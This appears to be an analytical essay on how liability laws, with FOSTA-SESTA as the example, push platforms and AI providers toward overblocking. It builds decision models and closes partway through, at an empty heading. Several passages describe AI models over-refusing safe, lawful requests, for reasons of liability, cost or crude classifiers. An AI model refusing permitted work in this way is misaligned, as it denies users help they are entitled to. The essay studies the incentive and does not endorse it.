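# Liability rules and overblocking by AI providers, with evidence from FOSTA-SESTA

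## Section 230, the 2018 trafficking law and the meaning of overblocking

Overblocking is the removal or refusal of lawful and useful material along with the harmful material a company means to stop. A spam filter that hides a job offer overblocks, and so does a website that closes its whole dating section because some advertisers may be criminals. Statisticians would call both mistakes false positives, because they treat something harmless as harmful. A false negative is the opposite mistake, in which harmful material gets through. If a law holds companies liable for false negatives but never for false positives, they have a reason to block too much.

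That incentive may also affect AI providers, the companies that develop AI models or offer them to users. When a model declines a request that it could have answered safely and lawfully, it over-refuses, which is the AI form of overblocking. The best-documented evidence on how strongly a liability rule would push providers toward over-refusal comes from websites. In April 2018 the United States enacted the *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (2018), which exposed websites to criminal and civil liability for promoting prostitution or facilitating sex trafficking. The law is usually called FOSTA, or FOSTA-SESTA because Congress included parts of a Senate bill called the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act.

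FOSTA covers both sex trafficking and prostitution, which US law otherwise treats separately. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains the difference. Sex trafficking is commercial sex brought about by force, fraud or coercion, or involving anyone under 18, in which case prosecutors need not prove force. It does not have to involve crossing a border. Prostitution is a crime in 49 of the 50 states (Nevada allows it at licensed venues in some counties) but is not in itself a federal crime. Sex work is a wider term for the exchange of sexual services for money by consenting adults, legal or not. Scholars and advocates disagree about whether prostitution is itself a form of exploitation. Websites have difficulty telling trafficking from prostitution. Justice Department officials told GAO that advertisements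 rarely, if ever, indicate trafficking.

The distinction also affects what counts as overblocking. Removing a forum where sex workers warn each other about violent clients is overblocking, and so is removing a personal ad from someone looking for a date, because both are lawful and useful. In most of the country an advertisement for paid sex offers something illegal, so removing it is not overblocking in the strict sense, even if the removal harms the person who posted it.

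### Standards of liability

Suppose a trafficker posts an ordinary-looking advertisement on a classified-ads site. Under strict liability, the site owes the victim damages even if it screened the advertisement with the best tools available. Under negligence, it pays only if it skipped a precaution a reasonable site would have taken, such as checking the phone number against a list the police had circulated. Under a knowledge standard, it pays only if it knew what the advertisement was, perhaps because the victim's mother had written to its staff. Some versions also hold the site liable if it *should* have known, which brings the rule close to negligence.

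A safe harbour instead protects anyone who meets conditions listed in advance. If the condition is removing an advertisement within a day of a complaint, a site that does so is protected even if the victim has already been harmed. US copyright law has a rule of this kind, called notice and takedown. Criminal statutes often require intent, meaning that the defendant acted in order to bring about the result. Intent is harder to prove than knowledge.

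Real statutes mix these standards. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (Albert, Armbruster and colleagues, 2021), a provision-by-provision analysis written for a collective led by sex workers, gives the federal sex trafficking statute as an example. To convict someone of advertising a trafficked adult, prosecutors must prove that the advertiser knew of the force, fraud or coercion. If the victim is a minor whom the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to observe, courts apply strict liability regarding the victim's age.

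### Section 230 before 2018

In the 1990s, two US court rulings gave online services a reason not to review what their users posted. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court held that CompuServe, an online service, was not liable for a post it had neither reviewed nor known about, much as a bookshop is not liable for every page on its shelves. Four years later, a New York court ruled against a competitor, Prodigy, which advertised that it moderated its boards. The court treated Prodigy like a newspaper, responsible for everything it carried, even posts that nobody at the company had read. A service that removed some bad posts therefore became liable for the ones it missed, and could avoid that liability by removing nothing. *The politics of Section 230 reform*, a history of the law from the think tank Brookings, calls this the "moderator's dilemma", a term from Eric Goldman, a law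 professor at Santa Clara University.

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which the U.S. Code lists as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Its best-known provision, (c)(1), bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. If a user defames a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not the site. Provision (c)(2) protects a site from liability for restricting, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even where the Constitution protects that material. A website therefore had protection whether it left material up or took it down.

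Courts read (c)(1) broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL kept its protection even after the target of a defamatory post had told the company about it. The judges reasoned that making services liable once they were notified would discourage them from monitoring their content, which Congress had wanted to encourage.

There were limits. Section 230 never protected anyone from federal criminal law or from intellectual property claims. Nor did it protect material that a site had helped to create. In 2008 a federal appeals court found that Roommates.com, which required its users to answer set questions about whom they would live with, was partly the developer of the discriminatory answers. (Whether text written by an AI model falls on the protected side of that line is a separate dispute.)

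Before 2018, federal prosecutors could already charge website operators with sex trafficking or use the Travel Act of 1961, which punishes people who use interstate channels, including websites, to promote prostitution that state law forbids. According to GAO, they secured the first federal conviction of a platform operator for facilitating prostitution in a case linked to the 2014 seizure of the site MyRedBook. State prosecutors and victims had a much harder time. In 2012 a federal court blocked a Washington State law against publishing sex advertisements that depicted minors, partly because the law conflicted with Section 230. In 2016 a California state court dismissed pimping charges against the people behind the classified-ads site Backpage, though money-laundering charges filed the next year went ahead.

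### Backpage and the case for a new law

FOSTA's sponsors had the site Backpage in mind. Ripon Advance reported that Senator Rob Portman led a two-year investigation of it, and his subcommittee published its findings in 2017. Many adults used Backpage to sell sex by choice and to find clients without working on the street. The subcommittee found that the site also carried a significant number of trafficking-related advertisements, some of them for minors. According to Brookings, when an advertisement contained words such as "teenage", "rape" or "little girl", Backpage regularly deleted the words and published the rest. This removed signs that might have led investigators to victims.

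Three women had sued Backpage, alleging that traffickers had sold them through the site when they were minors. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2016 because their claims treated Backpage as the publisher of other people's advertisements, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A documentary about the women, *I Am Jane Doe*, came out in the year members of Congress drafted the bills. Representative Ann Wagner, who introduced the House version, argued that victims needed "a pathway to justice". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, recalled being told almost a decade earlier that Section 230 prevented him from pursuing Craigslist. Supporters had a strong central argument that a company that knowingly profits from trafficking should be liable to the people it has hurt, and that those people should not have to wait for a federal prosecutor to act.

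The House Judiciary Committee's report explains why a law against trafficking also covers prostitution. Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a defendant knew a specific victim was being trafficked, but advertisements almost never revealed trafficking and victims often would not cooperate. The committee concluded that an offence of promoting or facilitating prostitution would be "far more useful to prosecutors". Congress included consensual sex work in the law because consent was hard to disprove.

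Albert and colleagues reply that Section 230 was a smaller obstacle than Congress thought. It had never blocked a federal prosecution of Backpage. The three women who sued had not argued that Backpage helped write the advertisements, an argument that could have defeated its protection. The Senate's evidence about editing later made that argument much easier to make. This is right about the law, but it did little to help plaintiffs who had already lost.

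The large technology companies opposed the bill at first. In November 2017 the Internet Association, a lobbying group whose members included Facebook and Google, endorsed a revised version.

### What FOSTA changed

FOSTA created a federal crime, section 2421A of title 18, which applies to anyone who owns, manages or operates a website or other online service with the intent "to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person". The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. It rises to 25 years if the defendant promotes or facilitates the prostitution of five or more people, or acts in reckless disregard of the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking. Even in a recklessness case, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended to promote or facilitate prostitution. Anyone injured by either aggravated version of the offence can sue for damages. Defendants can defend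 against charges of the basic offence or the five-person version by proving that promoting prostitution is legal in the place they targeted.

Congress did not define "promote", "facilitate" or "prostitution", and it was unclear whether "operates" could cover an ordinary user of a site. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group for sexual freedom, challenged the law as unconstitutional. In 2018 the trial court read the crime as requiring intent to further a specific unlawful act, which would exclude health and safety advice. The appeals court disagreed in 2020, noting that to facilitate something ordinarily means to make it easier, so the crime might reach a forum that helped sex workers with payment processors. The appeals court was deciding only whether the plaintiffs could bring the case, but a cautious company lawyer would have taken its broader reading seriously.

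On 7 July 2023, the D.C. Circuit read FOSTA more narrowly in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America* (2023). The court found the law neither overbroad nor unconstitutionally vague (Kokotakis, 2023, *DC Circuit Court Upholds but Narrows FOSTA*). It treated "promote or facilitate" as a form of aiding and abetting. It also ruled out applying the crime to speech that argues for legal prostitution or educates people about it, which the plaintiff welcomed in the Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA* (2023). EFF, a digital-rights group that opposed the law, called the narrowing a significant improvement but thought that online services still faced uncertainty. Websites had by then spent five years without this guidance.

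The law also made three exceptions to Section 230. Victims can bring a federal civil claim against a website if the conduct behind the claim amounts to the federal crime of sex trafficking. States can prosecute conduct that would violate the federal sex trafficking statute. They can also prosecute conduct that would violate section 2421A if promoting prostitution is illegal in the place the defendant targeted. All three exceptions also apply to conduct from before the law took effect. FOSTA separately allowed state attorneys general to sue traffickers and their accomplices on behalf of residents.

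The mental state required for the civil claim is unclear because the civil and criminal statutes set different standards. The civil statute covers anyone who benefits from a venture they "knew or should have known" was engaged in trafficking, which appears to be a negligence standard. But the exception to Section 230 applies only if the conduct also violates the criminal statute, which requires knowledge for advertising.

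FOSTA's remaining change was to the criminal trafficking statute, which punishes people who knowingly benefit from "participation in a venture" that engages in trafficking. Congress had never defined that phrase. The first House draft would have covered reckless conduct that in any way aided a violation. The first Senate draft required a site to know what it was doing, but not to know that trafficking resulted. After industry witnesses warned that innocent businesses could face prosecution, the Senate settled on "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" a violation. Albert and colleagues still find this wording ambiguous, because "knowingly" might apply only to the assistance or also to the trafficking, though the drafting history favours the second reading. The Justice Department, by contrast, warned on the day of the House vote that the new definition would make prosecution harder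 by adding elements to prove.

FOSTA's exceptions do not affect Section 230(c)(2)(A), which protects sites that remove material in good faith. This matters a good deal for overblocking, because Congress reduced the protection for leaving content up but kept the protection for taking it down. Goldman has suggested that a site might use (c)(2)(A) as a defence for items it missed while moderating in good faith, but in 2019 he described the argument as untested. Users who lose lawful posts or accounts have little recourse, because a private company's removal decision does not normally violate the First Amendment.

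FOSTA is far from a strict liability law. On a careful reading, the new crime posed little risk to a site that carried ordinary personal ads and did not intend to promote prostitution. Federal prosecutors had charged it in only one case by March 2021. Albert and colleagues conclude that the law's legal effects were modest and that companies' reactions went well beyond them. If so, FOSTA is better evidence of how companies respond to a frightening, unclear risk than to a large, certain one.

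### Six weeks in 2018

The House passed FOSTA by 388 votes to 25 on 27 February 2018, and the Senate passed it by 97 to 2 on 21 March, according to Ifrah Law's *Congress Passes the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking* (2018). On 23 March, Craigslist closed its personals section. On 29 and 31 March, federal judges in Massachusetts and Florida refused to dismiss civil suits against Backpage because the site might have helped develop the advertisements. Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April. President Trump signed the bill on 11 April.

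The seizure of Backpage did not depend on FOSTA, because prosecutors relied on statutes already in force. *The Backpage.com Bust* (Garcia, 2018), written for a US government commission on human rights and security, describes a 93-count indictment of seven people for facilitating prostitution and money laundering. The seizure removed the largest commercial sex site in the country five days before the president signed FOSTA. Anyone who lost clients or income that April could have lost them because of the seizure, FOSTA, or both.

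The early figures do not separate the effects of the seizure and the law. Garcia reports an estimate by Rob Spectre, head of the data company childsafe.ai, that online sex advertisements in the United States fell from about 2.75 million in March to 1 million in April. The difference between those months includes the effects of the seizure, the signing of the law and any changes sites made voluntarily in anticipation. Garcia credits the seizure and the law jointly, and GAO also says both disrupted the market. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs more detailed data, such as daily counts or figures for cities that relied on Backpage to different degrees.

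Craigslist is a clearer case because no agency had seized its personals section or ordered it shut. The company closed the section 19 days before the bill became law. The bill's exceptions to Section 230 also covered earlier conduct, so a site that waited for the signature would only have added to its legal exposure.

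## Theory: why liability can make refusal the cheapest choice

Legal scholars call decisions like the one Craigslist made collateral censorship, in which one party suppresses another's speech because it fears liability for carrying it. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down an ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books whether or not they knew what was in them. The justices reasoned that a cautious bookseller would stock only what he had inspected, so "the bookseller's burden would become the public's burden" and lawful books would disappear from the shelves along with obscene ones.

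*Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu, 2011) builds on law review articles by Michael Meyerson (1995) and Jack Balkin (1999). Meyerson observed that distributors have "no strong personal stake in the communication", so a threat that makes an author careful will make a distributor even more careful. Balkin pointed out that this caution suppresses lawful speech. Wu adds that any liability for speech silences some people, including authors who censor themselves, but intermediaries pose a special problem because they suppress more than the author would have. This distinction matters later for AI.

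Someone who posts a true allegation against an employer may want to build a reputation, take revenge or warn others. The message board that carries the post gets none of these benefits, and its advertising income hardly depends on any single post. The poster also knows whether the allegation is true, while the board would have to check thousands of posts quickly. Wu concludes that genuine whistleblowing, which is among the most useful speech, is also among the most likely to be removed, because it carries the most legal risk.

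The board therefore bears the cost of harm but gets little of the value of lawful speech. It also faces almost no penalty for deleting too much, because its users have little legal recourse.

### A decision rule

The argument is easier to test as a comparison of amounts. Let *v* be what an AI provider gains by answering a request instead of refusing it, including any future business that a refusal would lose. Let *p* be the chance that the answer leads to a successful claim, and *D* the cost of that claim, legal fees included. The provider does better by answering when

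*v* > *p* × *D*.

Now let *V* be the full value of the answer to everyone, the provider included, and *H* the harm to the victim. Answering is worthwhile overall when

*V* > *p* × *H*.

(Using the same *p* in both lines assumes that every harm leads to a successful claim and that no claim succeeds without one.)

The two tests can give different results when *D* is larger than *H*, for example because fees or punitive damages are added to compensation. They can also give different results when *v* is smaller than *V*, because most of the benefit of an answer goes to the person who asked. The gap between *v* and *V* remains even if courts set damages equal to the harm.

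Suppose someone asks a free chatbot whether two common medicines are safe to take together. All the figures here are invented. The answer is worth $1 in total, including 2 cents to the provider. One answer in a million leads to an injury that costs the victim $200,000. The victim recovers that sum in a lawsuit, which costs the provider another $100,000 in fees. Each answer therefore carries 20 cents of expected harm and 30 cents of expected liability. The provider would lose 28 cents on average by answering, so it refuses, and each refusal loses 80 cents of net value (70 cents if the legal fees count as a loss). The provider would refuse even without the fees, because the 20 cents of expected damages is ten times its gain.

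The table changes one term at a time. The provider's gain stays at 2 cents and the full value at $1.

| Case | Expected liability per answer | Expected harm per answer | Provider's cheaper choice | Better choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.30 | $0.20 | Refuse | Answer |
| Vaguer law | $0.90 | $0.20 | Refuse | Answer |
| Fixed damages of $1 million | $1.10 | $0.20 | Refuse | Answer |
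| Classifier catching 90% of harmful requests: unflagged requests | $0.03 | $0.02 | Refuse | Answer |
| Classifier catching 99%: unflagged requests | $0.003 | $0.002 | Answer | Answer |
| Classifier catching 99%: flagged requests | $29.70 | $19.80 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harm 100 times rarer, classifier catching 99%: flagged requests | $0.30 | $0.20 | Refuse | Answer |

In the second row, the provider's lawyers cannot tell whether a court would also hold the company liable for injuries its answers did not cause, so they triple their estimate of *p* even though the harm has not changed. A specialist medical service that earned 50 cents per answer would have answered under the clearer law but now refuses.

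Fixed damages have a stronger effect. If a statute sets the award at $1 million regardless of the injury, expected liability is $1.10, which is more than the answer is worth to everyone combined. Even a provider that captured all of that value would refuse to answer.

A classifier is software that sorts requests by risk. Suppose it flags one request in a hundred. If it catches 99% of the harmful ones, liability works as its supporters intend: the provider answers the unflagged requests, which are safe enough, and refuses the flagged ones, which are dangerous enough that refusing is right. If it catches only 90%, expected liability on each unflagged request is 3 cents, more than the provider's 2-cent gain from answering, so the provider refuses everything. This modest difference in accuracy determines whether the provider answers 990,000 of every million requests.

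In the last row, the injury happens once in a hundred million answers. Without a classifier, expected liability would be a third of a cent per answer, and the provider would answer everyone. With one, the provider refuses the 1% of requests that are flagged, because the risk is concentrated there. Yet it takes about a million of those refusals to prevent one injury, and together they cost five times as much as the injury. A better detector can therefore introduce needless refusals when the harm is very rare.

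Legal fees matter even when the company would win. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that defends Section 230, cites estimates by the start-up group Engine that a motion to dismiss a case usually costs $15,000 to $40,000. A case that goes further can cost hundreds of thousands. These are an advocate's figures, but even at half the amount, a company with little revenue cannot treat such a case as a routine expense.

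### When overblocking is certain and when it is not

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, and Pengfei Zhang, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, worked out a general version of this rule in *From the DMCA to the DSA*, a 2023 symposium issue of the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. In their model, a platform knows only the probability that each post is harmful. They rank the posts from least to most likely to be harmful, so a moderation policy is a cut-off point beyond which the platform removes every post.

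Under complete immunity, the platform keeps whatever earns money. It may remove too little if harmful posts are profitable, or too much if valuable posts are not. Under strict liability, the platform always removes too much, including some posts worth having. Grimmelmann and Zhang's proof of this assumes that the platform captures only part of a post's value and that it cannot tell harmful posts from harmless ones. They conclude that strict liability is efficient if either assumption fails. Whether strict liability always leads to too much removal therefore depends on how well platforms can detect harmful posts, which is a factual question whose answer changes with technology.

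In the model, the platform can also pay to investigate a post. Investigating makes sense only when the chance of harm is in the middle of the range, where the answer could change the decision. But platforms stop investigating at too low a chance of harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a post is worth $10 to society as a whole and $4 to the platform, and that an investigation costs $2. Such posts are worth checking until the chance of harm reaches 80%, but the platform stops at 50% and deletes posts above that without checking them. An AI provider that earns 2 cents per answer would never pay a person to check one, so it must choose whether to answer or refuse based on what its software can detect.

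Whether a negligence rule avoids the problem depends on how clearly courts define reasonable care. Suppose a court would accept the 90% classifier in the table as reasonable. The provider then owes nothing for injuries from requests the classifier misses, so it answers all the unflagged requests, which it would have refused under strict liability. If nobody knows in advance what a court will accept, the provider again faces part of the liability risk.

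Economists disagree about which rule is better. In *Platform Liability Rules* (2023), Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier consider a platform that earns more revenue as it gains users but also causes more total harm. They find that both rules can lead to the same precautions, but favour strict liability because it also makes the platform take account of how its size affects total harm. Grimmelmann and Zhang argue that both rules can lead to excessive removal.

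### The moderator's dilemma

Under a knowledge standard, a company is liable only for what it knew about. Grimmelmann and Zhang agree that this can avoid overblocking when the company already has that knowledge, because it can remove the harmful item and leave everything else alone. But a company partly controls what it knows, so basing liability on knowledge may reward not looking.

A hypothetical classified-ads site earns $10 on each of 1,000 advertisements. If nobody reads them, the site doesn't know what they contain, so it isn't liable for them and earns $10,000. If staff read them at a cost of $1 each, they find 20 that are plainly criminal and another 100 that look suspicious, of which five are harmful. A court might later decide that the staff knew about those five, so the site deletes all 100 along with the 20 criminal ones, which leaves it with $7,800. Reading the advertisements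 therefore removes 25 harmful ones and 95 harmless ones, and the site earns $2,200 less than if it had left them all unread and online.

This is a version of the moderator's dilemma that the Prodigy ruling created in 1995. Grimmelmann and Zhang show why the Prodigy rule can be worse than either immunity or ordinary strict liability. Platforms already have reason to remove the most repellent material because it drives users away, and removing it also benefits the public most. A rule that makes platforms liable if they moderate could discourage them from doing so.

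Legislators can stop ignorance from protecting a site by adding "or should have known", but the site then has an incentive again to delete anything doubtful, especially if courts infer knowledge from a high probability of harm. Liability after a complaint has a similar weakness. A complaint is useful only if the sender has checked the facts. If complaining is free, people can complain about anything they dislike, and the site faces much the same choice as under strict liability.

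Miriam Buiten, Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz made a related criticism of European law in a 2020 article. According to Grimmelmann and Zhang's summary, they argued that the EU's e-Commerce Directive discouraged platforms from monitoring because it lacked American-style protection for "Good Samaritan" moderation. They made this as a policy argument, without a mathematical model.

AI providers face a version of the dilemma when they test their own products. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) describes how researchers spend many hours on red teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful output so that developers can fix it. If a court treated the test records as proof that the company knew of a danger, a company that tested less would have fewer records that could be used against it.

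### Conditions under which liability helps

Nothing so far shows that immunity is better. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that connects firms with users, as a social network connects advertisers with its members. Some firms are harmful. They gain more from each contact than safe firms do, but the harm to users is greater than that gain. The platform charges firms a fee per contact and can also spend money to detect and block the harmful ones.

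If harmful firms can pay for all the damage they cause, the threat of being sued keeps them away and platform liability is unnecessary. But some harmful firms are "judgment-proof", meaning that they have too little money for a lawsuit to deter them. If these firms are less willing to pay for the platform than other firms are, liability gives the platform a reason to raise its fee, which drives them out. Otherwise, liability gives the platform a reason to look for them. The best level of liability may still be lower than the harm that harmful firms don't pay for, because the platform ignores part of what firms gain from using it and could spend too much on detection.

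The case for liability also depends on whether people consented to the interaction that harmed them. A shopper chooses each purchase, but a person who sees a fraudulent advertisement on a social network did not agree to see it. If shoppers can see how carefully a marketplace checks its sellers, and they bear all the harm themselves, they will pay less on a careless one. This already punishes the marketplace, so liability may do more harm than good. Liability is useful again if shoppers cannot see the checks or if other people are harmed.

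One result appears to contradict the theory of overblocking. When Hua and Spier allow for false positives, the best level of platform liability stays the same or rises. A platform that wrongly blocks a safe firm loses that firm's fee, which makes it reluctant to screen. In their main model, users also gain nothing from contact with firms, and even safe firms carry a small risk, so a mistaken block slightly benefits users. That assumption may fit advertising, but it fits poorly with a forum where sex workers exchange warnings or a chatbot's answer to a medical question, where users bear most of the harm from a mistaken block. The result depends on who benefits from the blocked item, and for most AI answers that is the person asking.

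The theoretical model still helps to sort AI cases. The case for provider liability is strong when someone uses an AI system to write fraudulent emails, because the victims never agreed to anything and the fraudster may be impossible to find or unable to pay. It is weaker when a subscriber gets poor advice about a holiday budget, because the subscriber bears the loss and can switch to a competitor.

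### The argument against immunity

Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, make the fullest economic case against immunity. They argue that immunity amounts to setting damages at zero, whatever the harm. In the decision rule, *D* is then zero, so the provider answers whenever it gains anything, even if it earns 2 cents from an answer that does $50 of damage to a stranger.

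They accept that excessive damages cause overblocking, and they propose basing damages on net harm, which is the harm minus the benefits to other people. In their example, a user's content causes harm of 40, gives other users a benefit of 15 and earns the platform 30. The content is worth keeping because its total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm. Liability for the full 40 would make the platform remove it. Liability for 25, the harm minus the users' benefit, leaves the platform with a profit of 5, so it keeps the content. If the platform earned only 10, the content would not be worth keeping, and the platform would remove it under the same damages of 25.

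This works because the harm is certain, but it is harder to apply when harm is rare. In the medicine example, a court sees only the one answer that caused an injury, and subtracting the 98 cents that this answer was worth to others barely changes an award of $200,000. To give the provider the right incentive, the court would also have to credit it with the benefit of the other 999,999 answers, about $980,000 in total. That exceeds the harm, so the correct damages would be zero. The net-harm principle therefore supports immunity for requests of this kind, and substantial liability for requests where harm is common or the benefit small. Spier and Van Loo acknowledge that getting damages right "will not be easy", but they consider an imprecise estimate better than setting damages at zero in every case.

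Their other arguments are harder to answer. Many victims never sue, because they do not know who is responsible or cannot afford a case. If only one injured person in twenty recovered anything in the medicine example, expected liability would fall from 30 cents to 1.5 cents and the provider would answer. Providers may therefore face much less liability than the statute provides for, and people who predict mass refusal often overlook this. Automated screening has also made it cheaper to find harmful material than it was in 1996. Spier and Van Loo note that Facebook disables more than a billion accounts a year, largely through automation.

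In a study of innovation among American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that, up to a moderate level, greater liability risk was associated with more spending on research and development. It was associated with less spending only at high levels. The finding concerns physical products, but it is a reason to doubt that liability at any level must suppress new services.

The risk of losing customers also discourages needless refusal. A user who pays $20 a month and keeps getting refusals can leave. Suppose a subscriber is worth $200 in future income and one needless refusal raises the chance of cancellation by 0.2 percentage points. Refusing then loses the provider 40 cents on average, which is more than the 30 cents it risks by answering. Competition and reputation also raise *v* towards *V*.

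Wu reports this argument from advocates of intermediary liability but doubts that market pressure is enough, because users often have little real choice and cannot easily tell what a company has suppressed. The doubt is most justified when a refusal affects few users. A provider that stops answering a type of question asked by one customer in a thousand risks losing only those customers. People who ask about sex work, drug use or suicide may also be reluctant to complain in public. The market argument is strongest for common requests from paying users, such as help with code, because a needless refusal is obvious and users can easily try a rival.

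### From hosting to generating

The theory of collateral censorship concerns companies that carry other people's words, but language models generate their own text. Henderson and colleagues explain that these models predict each next word from the prompt and the words already produced, and generally do not copy passages from their sources. *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2023) states that Section 230 protects a company only if the company did not author the content. AI providers may therefore be unable to use that defence. Henderson and colleagues think its availability will depend on technical details of each system, and they argue against both general immunity and broad liability.

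Wu argues that immunity should not apply when a company is really the original speaker, because defamation law and similar rules already allow for what speakers stand to gain and lose. This seems to support ordinary liability for AI providers, but his account of why people speak does not fit them. A provider has no grievance to air through a particular answer about medicines, no reputation to build with it and no first-hand knowledge of the facts. Although it resembles an author in law, its incentives are closer to those of a message board. If that is right, liability designed for authors will make AI providers refuse more than authors would, even though, strictly speaking, they are not censoring anyone else's speech.

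Overblocking is also harder to notice when an AI model refuses a request than when a website deletes a post. Someone whose post is deleted usually finds out, can object and may publish it elsewhere. After a refusal, there is no author to object and no text to show a journalist or a court, because the useful answer was never written. The user may not know that a safe answer was possible.

Refusing a request also costs an AI provider very little. A website that closes a section loses its listings and the traffic they brought, while a model's refusal is a sentence or two that takes less computing than a full answer. If users pay a flat monthly fee, the provider earns nothing extra from one more answer, so refusing can save money even without liability, unless the user might leave. Developers can also make a model more cautious with every user at once by retraining it.

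AI providers can avoid overblocking more easily than websites can, if they have a reason to spend money on it. A website usually chooses between leaving a post up and taking it down. An AI provider can also have its model respond with a question about what the user needs, a warning, or an answer that leaves out a dangerous detail. Each of these can reduce the risk while preserving most of the value. The provider also sees the request before anything harmful exists, while a website often learns of a post after people have read it.

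### What the theory predicts

If the theory is right, a law that increases liability for harmful content but adds none for blocking should lead companies to remove lawful material close to the legal line as well as unlawful material. It should also lead them to close whole categories when separating lawful from unlawful material costs more than the category earns. Craigslist's decision to close its personals section fits this prediction, but one company's choice is weak evidence. If most services removed only what the law forbade, that would count against the theory.

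The theory predicts that companies will close free and marginal features first, because they earn least from them, while businesses that depend on the material will try to stay open, change their rules or move abroad. Vague laws and large fixed penalties should cause more withdrawal than clear laws with the same average cost. Small firms should be more likely to leave than large ones with legal departments, though large firms are also more attractive to sue. Under a knowledge standard, some services should monitor less and others should delete far more than they need to.

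AI refusals on a subject, including refusals of harmless questions, should rise after a lawsuit or a new law makes the subject risky. The increase should be greater in free products than in paid ones, and for unusual requests than for common ones. As classifiers improve, needless refusals should fall without an increase in harm, except perhaps for very rare harms. The opposing theory predicts that competition will keep needless refusals low even under substantial liability, and that harm will decline. If a liability law produced a clear fall in injuries and little change in lawful answers, the evidence would favor Spier and Van Loo.

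## What platforms changed after the law

Craigslist publicly blamed FOSTA for the closure of its personals section. Few companies were as direct, and many changes that journalists and campaigners have since attributed to the law may have had other causes. To judge whether the law caused a change, it helps to ask whether the company named the law, whether the change coincided with it, whether the change applied only in the United States, and whether the company had another reason to act.

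No single piece of evidence settles whether the law caused a platform's change. A company that disliked the law could blame it for an unpopular decision, and a change made in April 2018 may have been a reaction to the seizure of Backpage. A change that affects only American users is strong evidence that the law was the cause, because bad publicity and nervous advertisers usually matter in other countries too. A worldwide change is weak evidence against the law's influence, since one rule for everybody is cheaper to run than two.

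| Change | Named the law? | Timing | US only? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist closes its personals | Yes | Two days after the Senate vote | Yes | Earlier pressure over trafficking |
| Pounced.org closes | Yes | Around the signing | No | Small volunteer staff |
| The Erotic Review blocks US visitors | Not known | By June 2018 | Yes | Seizure of Backpage |
| Reddit bans escort forums | In court, two years later | Day after the Senate vote | No | Wider ban on trade in regulated goods |
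| Facebook broadens its sexual solicitation rule | No | Six months after the signing | No | Staff wanted clearer rules |
| Tumblr bans adult content | No | Nearly eight months after the signing | No | Removal from Apple's store, advertising |

Some of these companies closed a service or a section of it. Others banned a category of material, and some of those enforced the ban with automated filters, which caught the widest range of harmless material.

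### Closed services and sections

Craigslist removed the personals section from its U.S. site on 23 March 2018, according to an NPR story carried by Connecticut Public (2018). The company wrote that any service can be misused and that it could not take such a risk "without jeopardizing all our other services". It therefore closed the section to all users, not only those who misused it.

Craigslist had already closed its adult advertising section in 2010, when Section 230 still protected it. A court opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Class 6* attributes that decision to concerns about sex trafficking, while Ifrah Law's *Why Did Craigslist End 'Adult Services' Section?* calls bad publicity a likelier motive than legal risk. Craigslist therefore did not need a new law to close a section. But the bad publicity had lasted for years, so it does not explain why the company later acted two days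 after the Senate vote on FOSTA.

Craigslist closed its Therapeutic Services section as well as its personals. *Declaration of Eric Koszyk* (2020) describes the effect on a licensed massage therapist in Portland, Oregon, who advertised in that section. Koszyk learned of the closure on 6 April. Four days later he tried to post the same advertisement under Skilled Services, and Craigslist blocked it. He estimated that he had found 90% of his clients through the site. Craigslist charged for these listings ($10 for a first advertisement when the fees began in 2009), so it gave up revenue as well as lawful advertisers. U.S. government lawyers accepted that the section had closed but argued, in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2020), that Koszyk could have used Yelp, Nextdoor or Facebook instead.

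Pounced.org, a free personals site for furries (fans of animal characters with human traits), gave the most detailed explanation of any service that closed (quoted in D'Adamo, 2018, *Declaration of Kate D'Adamo*). The volunteers who ran the site wrote that they did not promote prostitution but could not tell whether missing one advertisement that offered sex for something of value would count as facilitating it. They considered filtering posts but expected a filter to be "intrusive and ineffective" at their size. They also thought the law favoured large organisations with paid staff and lawyers. The theory predicts this behaviour from a small service with no revenue.

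The Erotic Review, a site for reviews of sex workers, closed its advertising forums to American users and later blocked all American visitors. D'Adamo reports no explanation from the company. American law probably prompted the block, since it applied only to visitors from the United States, but that law may not have been FOSTA. The charges against the operators of Backpage, a similar business, could have worried the company just as much. Closing the advertising forums was mostly not overblocking in the strict sense, but blocking all American visitors also cut them off from any lawful discussion on the site.

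D'Adamo's declaration has limits as evidence. She was an advocate for sex workers' rights and a board member of the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which was suing to overturn the law. She wrote only that many companies "appeared" to act out of fear. She also gets at least one date wrong. She says CityVibe, a site for adult advertisements, disappeared two days after the president signed the bill, which would be 13 April, but the article she cites is dated 23 March.

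### Banned categories at Reddit and Facebook

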